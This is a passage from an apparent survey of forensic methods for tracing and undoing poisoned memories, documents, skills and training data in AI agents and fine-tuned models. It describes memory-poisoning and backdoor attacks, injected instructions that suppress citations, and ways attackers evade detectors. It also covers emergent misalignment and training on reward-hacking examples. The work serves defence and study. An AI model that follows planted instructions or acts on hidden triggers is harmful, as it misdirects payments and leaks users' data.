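The removal test did badly because each planted text could usually produce the output without the others. Testing each passage alone worked nearly as well as TracLLM for the same reason, and it took far less time. But when the output required two planted texts together, testing each passage alone found only 14% of the hidden instructions and 36% of the false documents, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. AttnTrace found 98% and 99% in a similar test.

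Both methods have also found poisoned records in agent memory. The AttnTrace researchers used the *AgentPoison* attack on an agent that works with health records. They planted three malicious records in its memory, and the agent retrieved 50 records for each request. The five records AttnTrace picked included all three planted ones, and removing those five cut the attack success rate from 93% to 3%. Across four other versions of the trigger, AttnTrace found 94% to 100% of the planted records. TracLLM did about as well in the same kind of test. These records were easier to find than a laundered summary would be, because the attacker had written them directly and optimised them to control the agent.

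When a company doesn't provide its model's attention weights, AttnTrace gives the prompt and output to an open model and measures that model's attention instead. Using Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in for GPT-5, it found 92% of the passages with hidden instructions. Removing the five passages it picked reduced attack success from 60% to zero.

An attacker might try to write text that controls the model without drawing its attention. The AttnTrace researchers optimised planted texts for both aims at once, and AttnTrace still identified them in every successful attack.

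Raw attention scores can still mislead an investigator. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories. A harmless one scored highly for attention and relevance, but a routine-looking one contained the attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the memory with the address stopped the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

Asking the model which passages it used is quicker but easy to defeat. In the TracLLM tests, GPT-4o's citations for answers based on false documents had a precision of 0.77 to 0.88. Precision fell to between 0.37 and 0.55 when the researchers added instructions such as "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts.

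### Wrong answers from a document store

Two tools trace poison in the document stores that question-answering systems search. Both start when a user reports a wrong answer.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which retrieves the five documents closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce the reported answer. It sets aside those that are and searches again until it has found five clean documents. In tests on three datasets, it classified at least 97.4% of documents correctly.

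The tool then reruns the original question without the suspect documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, poisoning probably wasn't the cause, and the model may instead have learned something false. The tool can't trace attacks that aim for any wrong answer rather than a particular one, because the answer then gives too little information about which document caused it.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGOrigin, a method for finding the poisoned documents behind a wrong answer. To set how much of the store to examine, it ranks documents by similarity to the question and tests them in batches until enough batches fail to reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each document in that range on how high it ranks in the search, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It averages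 the three scores and clusters the results to separate poisoned documents from clean ones, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin judge each document separately, so they struggle with poison that works only in combination. The AttnTrace researchers split malicious instructions into four pieces and scattered them through a long text. RAGForensics found at most 13% of the pieces, RAGOrigin found 28% to 37%, and AttnTrace found 77% to 87%.

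### Auditing a memory store with MemAudit

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines a removal test with a search for memories that don't fit the rest of the store. It starts with a set of harmful events, each consisting of a request, the agent's harmful output and the memories the agent retrieved.

For each event, MemAudit deletes one retrieved memory, repeats the search and runs the agent again. The counterfactual score is

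CMIS(m) = h(original output) − h(output without m)

where *h* is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. A memory therefore scores 1 if deleting it prevents the harm and 0 if it doesn't. MemAudit adds up each memory's scores over all the events.

The structural anomaly score covers the whole store, including memories that played no part in the events. MemAudit links memories with similar meanings, and a language model trained to detect contradictions compares each linked pair. The score is

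CAS(m) = Σ w(m, n) × sim(m, n)

where the sum runs over each neighbour *n* of memory *m*, *w* measures how strongly the two conflict, and *sim* measures how similar their subjects are. The Harlow summary would score highly if the store also contained Harlow's real bank details. If it were the only memory about Harlow's account, there would be nothing for it to contradict.

MemAudit puts both scores on the same scale and combines them:

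DS(m) = 0.6 × CMIS(m) + 0.4 × CAS(m)

If the summary scores 1 on the removal test and 0.3 for anomaly, its total is 0.72. An outdated but harmless note might score 0 and 0.9, for a total of 0.36. MemAudit ranks all the memories by this total and deletes those at the top. It finishes scoring before it deletes anything, so that one deletion can't distort the next test.

The researchers tested it on two versions of the MINJA attack, in which an ordinary user plants false cases by asking questions. In the first, poisoned memories made the agent choose the wrong letter on multiple-choice questions that contained the word "food". In the second, they made a shopping agent buy a certain brand when the user asked for a toothbrush. Poisoned entries made up 20% of the memory in the first version and 15% in the second. The table shows attack success before and after deletion, including when each score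 was used alone.

| Setting and model | Before | Removal score only | Anomaly score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 46.1% | 45% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 45.6% | 50% | 0% |

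Deleting the same number of memories at random made little difference. Combining the two scores worked much better than using either alone, but the result depended heavily on using a weight of 0.6. At 0.4, attack success after deletion was 24% to 36%, and at 0.8 it was 19% to 40%. Tan and colleagues don't describe separate data for choosing the weight, so this weight may work less well on another memory store. They also don't report how many of the deleted memories were harmless.

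MemAudit stopped working when more of the memory was poisoned. With 25% poisoned in the question setting, attack success after deletion was 40% to 70%, close to the rate before deletion. With 24% poisoned in the shopping setting, it was 80% to 87%. (The paper gives two different figures for DeepSeek at 20% poisoning, 10% in the main results and 0% in this test.) When many memories are poisoned, removing one leaves others that can do the same harm, and none looks unusual because they are consistent with one another. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the whole memory in such cases.

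Above all, MemAudit can be used only after someone has noticed the harm. It also needs a way to detect the harm when it reruns the agent. In the shopping test, the researchers checked whether the agent had bought the attacker's product. In the Harlow case, the bank confirmed every transfer, so the company didn't know there was a harmful event to audit until Harlow complained. Only then could the company write a check that marked payments to the account ending 4471 as harmful.

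### A skill loaded many steps earlier

A skill may cause harm long before the final action. Suppose the agent loads the payment skill at step 2, copies the skill's account number into a plan at step 3, and sends the money at step 20. Deleting the skill from the prompt at step 20 would not stop the payment, because the plan still contains the number. The removal test would therefore identify the plan as the cause and miss the skill.

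The investigator therefore has to restart the run from before the agent loaded the skill. This requires a saved copy of the agent's state at that point, including its files and the state of its tools. Everything after that point has to run again, which takes more computation and gives the two runs more chances to diverge for reasons unrelated to the skill.

Pan and colleagues do something similar for memories. They restore the state just before an action and continue the run twice, once with the original memory and once with a version that a language model has edited to remove the suspected instruction. Editing the memory instead of deleting it keeps its useful facts, so a failure caused by missing information is less likely to be mistaken for evidence that the memory was poisoned. They then check whether the action changed, the attack stopped, a rule violation disappeared and the agent completed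 the user's task.

Testing *K* memories takes *K* extra runs, which is too slow while a user is waiting. Pan and colleagues use the results to train a smaller model that predicts each memory's risk before the agent acts.

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) annotated more than 1,300 agent runs to measure how well methods find distant causes. They labelled one primary cause in each run and, in some runs, a chain of later steps that carried it forward. In the example above, the skill would be the primary cause and the plan would be part of the chain. The accuracy of removal tests and another simple method varied widely between types of run. Because the benchmark allows only one primary cause per run, it cannot label cases where either of two memories would have been enough to cause the misbehavior.

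### When the same run turns out differently

Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, so an investigator who relies on a single rerun can blame the wrong memory. Suppose the agent makes the bad payment in 70% of runs, and the investigator tests five unrelated memories with one rerun each. Each rerun has a 30% chance of ending in a correct payment by luck. The chance of wrongly blaming at least one of the five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

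Pan and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating each comparison and taking the majority result. They also use the same random seed for both versions of a run. In the example, a majority vote over three reruns lowers the chance of wrongly blaming a given memory from 30% to 22%, and a vote over eleven lowers it to 8%. Testing five memories eleven times each means running the agent 55 times to investigate one payment.

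### Evidence about skills

Nobody appears to have tested TracLLM, AttnTrace or MemAudit on poisoned skills. Some studies run removal tests on skills, but they do so to measure whether benign skills are useful.

Two papers suggest that a poisoned skill would be hard to pick out. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) reports that, of 103 skills tried on 15 tasks with GPT-5.1, more than 90% helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A removal test on one failed task could therefore implicate a skill that wasn't poisoned but didn't suit the task. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) compares runs of the same task with skills switched on and off. The harmful skills matched the task description about as closely as the helpful ones, so an investigator can't rule out a skill because it looks relevant.

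*AECG* (2026) describes a cautious way to assign blame without rerunning the agent. Two language-model judges separately compare the text of each skill with the trace of a failed task. They may blame a skill only if a specific instruction in it matches an action by the agent that contributed to the failure. They must also consider other explanations, such as a broken tool or an agent that loaded the skill but didn't follow it. The system counts the failure against a skill only if both judges name the same one with enough confidence. If two skills contain the same bad instruction, the judges are supposed to name neither, and the investigator would need to rerun the task without each skill in turn, then without both.

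## Can a fine-tuned model's behaviour be traced to the examples that caused it?

An investigator who suspects a skill can delete it from the prompt and rerun the agent, but deleting a training example does not change a model that has already learned from it. Each training step adjusts the same parameters, starting from the values left by earlier steps, so no particular numbers in the finished weights belong to one example. The exact test is to retrain the model without the example and compare the two models. Testing 40,000 examples individually would take 40,000 extra training runs. This is infeasible for language models, as Li, Zhao and colleagues note in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), so researchers try to estimate what retraining would show.

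### Estimating the effect of one example

A model's *loss* on an output is high when the model gives that output a low probability. Training lowers the average loss over the examples. The *gradient* of a loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases.

Suppose training on *n* examples has reached the lowest possible average loss. The examples' gradients then cancel out, since otherwise a small change to the parameters would lower the average further. Removing an example with gradient *g* upsets this balance, and retraining would move the parameters until the remaining gradients cancel again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss. Where the curvature is high, a small move is enough. The Hessian, H, is a matrix of these curvatures with one entry for each pair of parameters, and the move is approximately

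H⁻¹g / n

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. To estimate the effect on the bad output, the investigator multiplies this move by the gradient of the loss on that output, *b*. Dropping the constant *n* gives the influence score:

influence = bᵀH⁻¹g

(The ᵀ indicates a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) A positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the bad output, making that output less likely.

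Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The main obstacle with larger models is the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of parameters. A rank-8 LoRA adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 parameters, so its Hessian has about 4.3 billion entries.

TracIn, a 2020 method, does not use the Hessian. One training step of size η on an example moves the parameters by −η*g*, which lowers the loss on the bad output by about η times the dot product of *b* and *g*. The dot product is therefore high when training on the example pushes the model towards the bad output.

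A hypothetical model with two parameters shows how the scores can differ. The gradient for the bad output, a payment to the account ending 4471, is (2, 1). The Hessian is diagonal, with a curvature of 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second.

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: payment to another supplier | (3, 0) | 2×3 + 1×0 = 6 | 2×3/10 + 1×0/1 = 0.6 |
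| B: payment to the account ending 4471 | (0, 2) | 2×0 + 1×2 = 2 | 2×0/10 + 1×2/1 = 2 |
| C: payment to Harlow's real account | (−1, −1) | −2 − 1 = −3 | −2/10 − 1/1 = −1.2 |

Both scores show that C works against the bad output, but the dot product ranks A above B. The first parameter might control the layout of every payment, in which case thousands of other examples would keep its value about the same if A were removed. The dot product does not account for those examples.

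The derivation of influence scores assumes that training has reached a minimum and that removing an example causes only a small change. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found the scores unstable and inaccurate in large networks.

### Comparing hidden states instead of parameters

Li and colleagues give two reasons why parameter gradients work badly for language models. The effect of one example is spread thinly over billions of weights, and short answers tend to produce larger gradients whatever their content. Their method, RepT, instead uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token.

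For each training example, RepT joins two vectors taken from the same layer. The first is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which reflects the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the answer, which shows how that state would have to change to make the answer more likely. RepT builds the same joined vector for the bad output and ranks the training examples by how closely their vectors match its direction. The layer used is usually the one whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before.

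The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data that contained known bad examples. In one test, these were answers to harmful requests. In another, the token "TY" at the start of a prompt triggered a change in the answer's sentiment. The third test used false facts, such as giving silver the chemical symbol Na. The table shows the share of bad examples among the 100 that each method ranked highest. Ranges cover results across the models and, for false facts, across two kinds of error. LESS is a gradient method that corrects for gradient length.

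| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 6–23% | 3–5% | 28–43% |
| TracIn | 11–27% | 5–7% | 34–46% |
| LESS | 43–56% | 5–10% | 18–26% |
| RepT | 98–100% | 100% | 88–98% |

The older methods did little better than picking at random on the backdoor, while RepT made almost no mistakes. RepT can also score individual words in an example. In the silver case, it highlighted "Na" in the examples that had taught the model the wrong symbol.

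These tests may have favoured RepT. The poisoned prompts and the prompts used to set off the backdoor all began with "TY", which would make their hidden states similar. The percentages measure whether a method finds the planted examples, not whether the behaviour would disappear without them.

### Bad behaviour that doesn't resemble its source

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Searching the training data for text similar to the harmful advice would find no matches.

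*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients could link a model's behaviour to the training examples that caused it. Its method, SimpleLoRIF, takes the dot product of compressed gradients, which it computes only for the last four blocks of the model. This made it fast enough to process 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors.

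They collected harmful answers from two models, one Qwen and one Mistral, that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matching secure ones by how closely each example's gradient aligned with those of the harmful answers.

The researchers report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen.

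With an AUC of 0.604, the insecure examples score higher on average, but the secure example still scores higher in about 40% of pairs containing one of each. The problem is worse when bad examples are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 examples are bad, and the scores of the good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of the good examples would flag about 18 bad ones at an AUC of 0.604 and about 61 at an AUC of 0.865, along with 990 good ones in both cases. Neither AUC is high enough to blame a single example, though the scores could help decide which examples to check first.

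The result also depends on which model computes the gradients. With the original models, before the insecure-code training, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so the secure examples usually ranked higher than the insecure ones. An investigator therefore needs the weights of the model that misbehaved.

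Reddy and colleagues also used SimpleLoRIF to filter a general training set. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned best with unsafe answers, about 188,000 examples, and trained three small models on the rest. They then attacked the models by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen and by 7 to 8 percentage points for the other two models. When a language-model judge instead chose which 20% to remove by looking for unsafe content, the success rate for Qwen was 47.3%.

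Removing more data didn't always help. For Llama, the attack succeeded 38% of the time with the full dataset, 30% after the researchers removed a fifth of it, and 39% after they removed two fifths. The filter helped when applied to a large batch, but it didn't show what effect any one example had. The removed examples included many simple arithmetic stories and failed attempts to run Python code, and Reddy and colleagues say only that these features may weaken safety.

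Researchers can test an influence ranking of training examples as a whole by retraining models on examples from different parts of it. *Concept Influence* (2026) does this with examples ranked by their estimated effect on emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that filtering examples by influence score changed the misalignment rate as predicted, and worked better than filtering by how wrong and assertive the advice was. But the most influential examples differed between models, and the scores did not measure how examples might act together.

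### Tracing backdoored code

Matching content works better when the bad output does resemble the training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for models that suggest the next lines of a program. An attacker can plant files in public code repositories so that a model trained on them suggests insecure code in certain contexts. When a user reports such a suggestion, CodeTracer searches for the responsible files without using gradients.

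A separate language model first describes the unsafe behaviour and extracts the relevant code. A search then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code. Finally, the language model compares each file with the description and decides whether the file does the same unsafe thing, even if the attacker has renamed variables or disguised an import.

The researchers usually hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability. After the researchers removed the files it identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Poison Forensics, a 2022 method that repeatedly clusters training examples and rules out those that seem clean, missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files. AttnTrace, designed to find passages in a prompt, missed 59% to 99%.

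In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false positive rate that rounds to zero. But only 20 files were poisoned, so about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. A company could delete every flagged file without losing much clean data, but it shouldn't ban contributors just because their files were flagged.

The tool also measures resemblance rather than cause, so it would be no use when the behaviour doesn't resemble the examples that caused it, as with harmful advice learned from insecure code or a preference that passes from one model to another through lists of numbers. Gao and colleagues warn that someone could invent a bad suggestion and report it to put the blame on another contributor's files, and they recommend that a person review the reports.

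### When the cause is a mixture

A deeper problem with scoring single examples is that an example's influence can depend on the rest of the training data. In their German-language experiment, Clarke and colleagues found that 5,000 poisoned number lists worked only when mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones, an effect they call homeopathic learning.

Extra training doesn't explain the effect. A model trained on the poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the full mixture, never answered in German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists, still without ordinary ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers, compared with 72% for the mixture. Removing the names from the lists, or replacing the ordinary lists with general instructions, also eliminated the effect. The ordinary data apparently has to show the same task without the trigger.

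Number lists are unusual training data, but the researchers found the same pattern with other kinds. They trained a model on examples of cheating a grading script, under a prompt that asked only for a passing grade. With that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When clean examples made up 80% of a training set of the same size, the figure rose to 15.7%. A white patch made an image classifier misread 9.8% of certain digits as a 7, and adding correctly labelled, patch-free digits to its training data raised this to 60.5%.

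Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has two features, the task (continuing a number list) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let *T* be the part of the German habit that the model links to the task and *M* the part it links to the name. With *p* poisoned lists and *k* ordinary ones, training picks the values that minimise

p(1 − T − M)² + kT² + 50T² + 1,500M²

The first term is the error on the poisoned lists, which contain both features, so *T* and *M* should add up to 1. The second is the error on the ordinary lists, which contain only the task, so *T* should be 0. The last two terms are penalties that keep the model close to its original state. The penalty on the name is larger because a name is a small part of the input, so the model has to change more to react to it. The constants 50 and 1,500 are illustrative.

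Setting the slopes of this expression to zero and solving gives

M = 1 / (1 + 1,500/p + 1,500/(50 + k))

With 5,000 poisoned lists, the values are:

| Ordinary lists | Linked to the task, T | Linked to the name, M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without ordinary lists, linking German to the task of continuing number lists is an easier way to fit the training data than linking it to the name. Ordinary conversations don't involve that task, so the habit never shows in them. With ordinary lists included, the link to the task fits the data poorly, so the model links German to the name instead, and the name can appear in any conversation.

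The formula also shows why scores for single examples can mislead. Removing one of 100,000 ordinary lists lowers *M* by about 0.00000009. These single effects add up to less than 0.01, yet removing all the ordinary lists lowers *M* by 0.73. For the poisoned lists, the single effects add up to 0.17, but removing them all lowers *M* by 0.76. An influence function estimates the effect of removing one example while all the others stay, so even a perfect estimate would not show how much each group matters.

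Training and testing a model on each batch separately doesn't reveal the problem either, because both models pass. Removing either batch from the mixture stops the German answers, so a removal test attributes the behaviour to both equally. The two memories that cause a bad payment only together are a similar case. Retraining can't show which batch an attacker planted, but a record of where each one came from might.

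The effect has limits. The language-model experiments used two small models, and nearly all the experiments trained LoRA adapters. One of the models learned the German habit from poisoned lists alone once it had trained on about 50,000 of them, which the regression doesn't explain. A dataset of risky financial advice also made a model misaligned without any clean data. Auditing a batch in isolation will therefore catch some poison.

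### Starting from the weights

All these methods need a bad output to trace, but a company may suspect that a model has a backdoor without having seen a bad output. If the company has both the base weights and the fine-tuned weights, it can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones and study the difference.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of identifying what fine-tuning changed in a model with 4 billion parameters. In one of the five backdoors it covers, a trigger string made the model mention whales in its answers. The best method finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed each layer's output matrices, then translates each direction into a ranked list of the words that the change makes more likely. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten.

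The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word, out of about 72,500 words, for three kinds of comparison. The last three columns show versions of the whale backdoor that could evade detection.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide traces on normal text | Internal units reordered | Only input-reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
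| Hidden states on normal text | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities on normal text | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No method resisted every evasion, so an investigator would need at least two. A high rank also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For a LoRA backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" ranked just as high in the control, because fine-tuning had affected refusals in both models.

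The backdoored examples in these experiments made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a realistic attack, the share would probably be much smaller, and the largest changes to the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate training.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, and does so without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly the change in the early layers' weights responds to that token:

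s = ‖ΔW x‖

Here ΔW is the change in a weight matrix, *x* is the token's usual input to that matrix in the base model, and the bars denote the length of the resulting vector. These raw scores are almost useless, because two harmless fine-tunes of the same base model give similar rankings (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore calculates the same scores for a handful of harmless fine-tunes and measures how many standard deviations the suspect's score lies above their average.

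Khilar tested a method that scores tokens to find a backdoor's trigger. The top-scoring token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models with fewer than half a billion parameters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. But an attacker who knows the method can add a penalty to the training that keeps the trigger's score down. This defeated the method in both designs tested, and the backdoor still worked every time.

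The weight changes that the method uses also don't cause the backdoor. After Khilar restored all of those weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Both approaches can supply a search term, although neither identifies a training example. An investigator who recovers "ledger" can search for examples that contain it. If the training record links each example to its trace, the investigator can find out which session or contributor they came from.

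### Using records to choose what to retrain

A record of where each training example came from makes retraining practical, because the examples can be tested by source instead of one at a time. Suppose the company in the Harlow case later trains an adapter on 40,000 examples from 20 offices, and the model pays the account ending 4471. The company can first detach the adapter and give the base model the same request. If the base model doesn't make the bad payment, the company can retrain the adapter without each office's examples in turn, which takes 20 runs instead of 40,000.

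Each run should train on the full mixture minus one office's data, because the backdoor may appear only if the model also trains on ordinary payments from other offices. The company should repeat each run with different random seeds, because results vary between runs. With three seeds, the test takes 60 runs, plus three with all the data for comparison. This is feasible when training a small adapter, but probably not when retraining all the weights of a large model.

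If two offices each supplied enough poisoned examples to cause the behaviour, removing either office's data would change little. There are 190 pairs of offices, so testing every pair three times would take 570 runs. Even if attribution scores are too weak to show that a particular example caused the behaviour, the company can add them up for each office and test the highest-ranking pairs first. It can also start with data derived from outside documents, if that data still has its trust labels.

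The same approach can test whether a teacher model passed on a hidden trait. The company keeps the prompts, regenerates the answers with a different teacher, and retrains. If the trait disappears, the original teacher's answers were needed to produce it, even if no single answer looks suspicious.

Information about each example's source belongs in separate metadata that the model never sees, not in the training text. Clarke and colleagues point out that a tag or template found only in one teacher's output could act as a trigger, like the name Michael. They suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from several sources, though they haven't tested this.

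## What happens to everything derived from a source that must be withdrawn?

A company that traces bad payments to a planted document can delete the document, but the agent will keep using the memories, skills and weights derived from it. The same problem arises when a person asks a company to erase their data. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who mentions her new door code, 74200, to her assistant. By the end of the day, the assistant has written the code into two memories, a daily summary and a separate fact. The following week, it uses the summary to write an entry in Alice's profile that repeats the code. Deleting Alice's message leaves all three copies.

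A poisoned document and a valid erasure request require the same search through the lineage graph, but the data found must be handled differently. A company that finds a poisoned document needs to stop agents from using it, and should keep a copy as evidence. After a valid erasure request, nobody should be able to read the data again, including someone who later steals a backup.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that forgetting in agent memory systems usually changes one copy of a record, while summaries and other derived copies survive. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested mainstream memory systems on 50 long dialogues, and none reliably forgot what the user had asked them to forget.

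### Suspend, rebuild, remove

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a general procedure:

1. Software follows the lineage graph from the withdrawn source to all its descendants.
2. It suspends them all, so that no agent can retrieve one during the repair.
3. It rebuilds each descendant that still has enough support, starting with those that others depend on. A model rewrites summaries and skills from the remaining sources, and further training adjusts weights.
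4. It returns a rebuilt item to service only if the item passes its checks and everything it depends on is back in service too. The rest stay out.

Suspension also has to cover sessions that are still running. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting a memory record didn't reduce leaks, because the session still held the information in summaries and pending plans. Telling the agent to forget the information failed once testers probed for it. Replaying the session from the point where the information entered was as effective as a full restart and required up to nine times less recomputation.

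Zhao and colleagues compared their procedure with six existing memory systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and Zep's Graphiti. After a source was deleted, corrected or replaced, those systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items available to agents. Their procedure left none, but that follows from its suspending every descendant of the source, and it assumes that the graph is complete.

The procedure returned much less to service. After deletions, it restored 22% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 5% on the other, because many items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source. After corrections, it restored 45% and 33%. A company can therefore expect to restore more if it gets the true bank details from Harlow than if it only deletes the false ones.

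### The Harlow skill with two clean traces

Suppose the skill compiler also used two clean traces, from payments made to Harlow's real account before the attack. The company now withdraws the vendor document.

| Item | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Vendor document | Removes it from the agent's reach and keeps a sealed copy |
| Purchase order | Nothing, since it doesn't descend from the document |
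| Intake trace | Keeps it as evidence, but blocks agents and compilers from reading it |
| Summary | Suspends it, then rewrites it from the purchase order, without bank details |
| Payment traces 1–3 | Treats them like the intake trace |
| Payment skill | Suspends it, then rebuilds it from the two clean traces |
| Traces of payments 4–9, which used the skill | Treats them like the intake trace |
| Tuned weights | Detaches the adapter and retrains it without the bad traces |

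Zep's skill service automates part of this. When a person deletes a trace or an event, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once, as Chalef and colleagues explain. The service then schedules a repair of each skill, and a background job removes the deleted content. (A company investigating an attack should copy the traces first.)

The rebuilt Harlow skill would have two supporting attempt families instead of five. If it had only one family, the service would class it as provisional and apply stricter checks, such as rejecting a procedure that kept identifiers from its source. The company should also stop counting payments 4–9 as successful trials. Counting them would make the search weight 0.87 instead of 0.67, with *k* still at 4.

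This rule doesn't cover the whole chain, because the skill cites the payment traces, not the vendor document. Someone has to follow the graph from the document to those traces and delete them. The rule also can't affect copies of the SKILL.md file in other products.

Zep removes a single fact only when no remaining source supports it. If a clinic deletes a patient's intake chat, Zep keeps the patient's penicillin allergy because the health record and the laboratory report still support it. It removes "Patient prefers contact by chat" because the chat was the only source for that fact.

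This rule works less well against poisoning. If an attacker plants the same false account number in two documents, deleting only one of them leaves the false fact in place. A fact that the deleted source contradicted also stays marked as out of date, so deleting the attacker's document wouldn't reinstate Harlow's real account. Zep also doesn't regenerate summaries that other sources still support. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes regenerating them, using the provenance graph to find the remaining messages.

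### Missing edges and finished actions

Withdrawal misses any descendant that the graph doesn't connect to the source. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the edges, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and when they dropped 5%, 61.8% did. One missing edge can hide everything beyond it. In the Harlow case, losing the edge from the intake trace to the summary would leave the summary, the skill and the weights in use.

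The company can search the memory store for the account number or similar text, but some information is hard to find that way. *MemCut* (2026) measured what could still be recovered after deletion. Facts that require linking several memories were the most recoverable in 12 of 16 set-ups, perhaps because those memories don't share the wording of the deletion request. More drastically, the company can suspend everything the agent wrote after the poison arrived, or restore an older copy of the whole memory, as Tan and colleagues suggest for heavily poisoned stores.

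Repairing the memory doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, but the company can use the log of later uses to identify the nine payments to dispute with its bank. After an erasure request, it can use the same log to find which emails or reports contained the person's data.

### Destroying keys instead of finding copies

Ameur and colleagues' system, LinEra, can make all memories derived from a source unreadable without having to find them. It encrypts every memory and computes the key for a derived memory from its parents' keys and a secret value of its own. Once the source's key is deleted, nobody can compute the keys of the memories derived from it, so even copies in old backups are unreadable.

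If all the keys came directly from one master secret, anyone holding that secret could recompute a deleted key. LinEra therefore arranges its secrets in a tree, in which each secret generates two more and nobody can compute a secret from the ones it generated. With four sources, the master generates L and R, L generates keys 1 and 2, and R generates keys 3 and 4. To forget source 1, the software deletes the master, L and key 1, and keeps key 2 and R. It can still generate keys 3 and 4 from R, but it can never recompute key 1.

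The researchers planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a small model write memories from those conversations. They then deleted the original messages and gave a simulated attacker all the files and the current keys.

| Method | Secrets at least partly recovered | Items erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 |
| A separate key for each item | 22 | 35 |
| LinEra, with the three most similar items as parents | 3 | 56 |
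| LinEra, with everything in the prompt as parents | 0 | 526 |

A separate key for each item protects the deleted message but not the model's copies of it. Choosing parents by similarity missed a few copies, and MemLineage can also miss a parent when a judge gives a low score.

Counting the whole prompt closes that gap but erases many harmless memories. If a memory draws on *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, it survives with a probability of about

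(1 − p)^f

When users delete 1% of messages, a memory based on 4 messages survives 96% of the time, compared with 37% for one based on 100 messages. In a larger test, deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages restored the quality of the agent's answers.

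LinEra can't erase copies made before the request, or other messages in which Alice repeated her code. It also doesn't cover model weights. For a poisoned source, suspension is usually better, because destroying the keys would destroy the evidence.

### Deleting from a log that keeps everything

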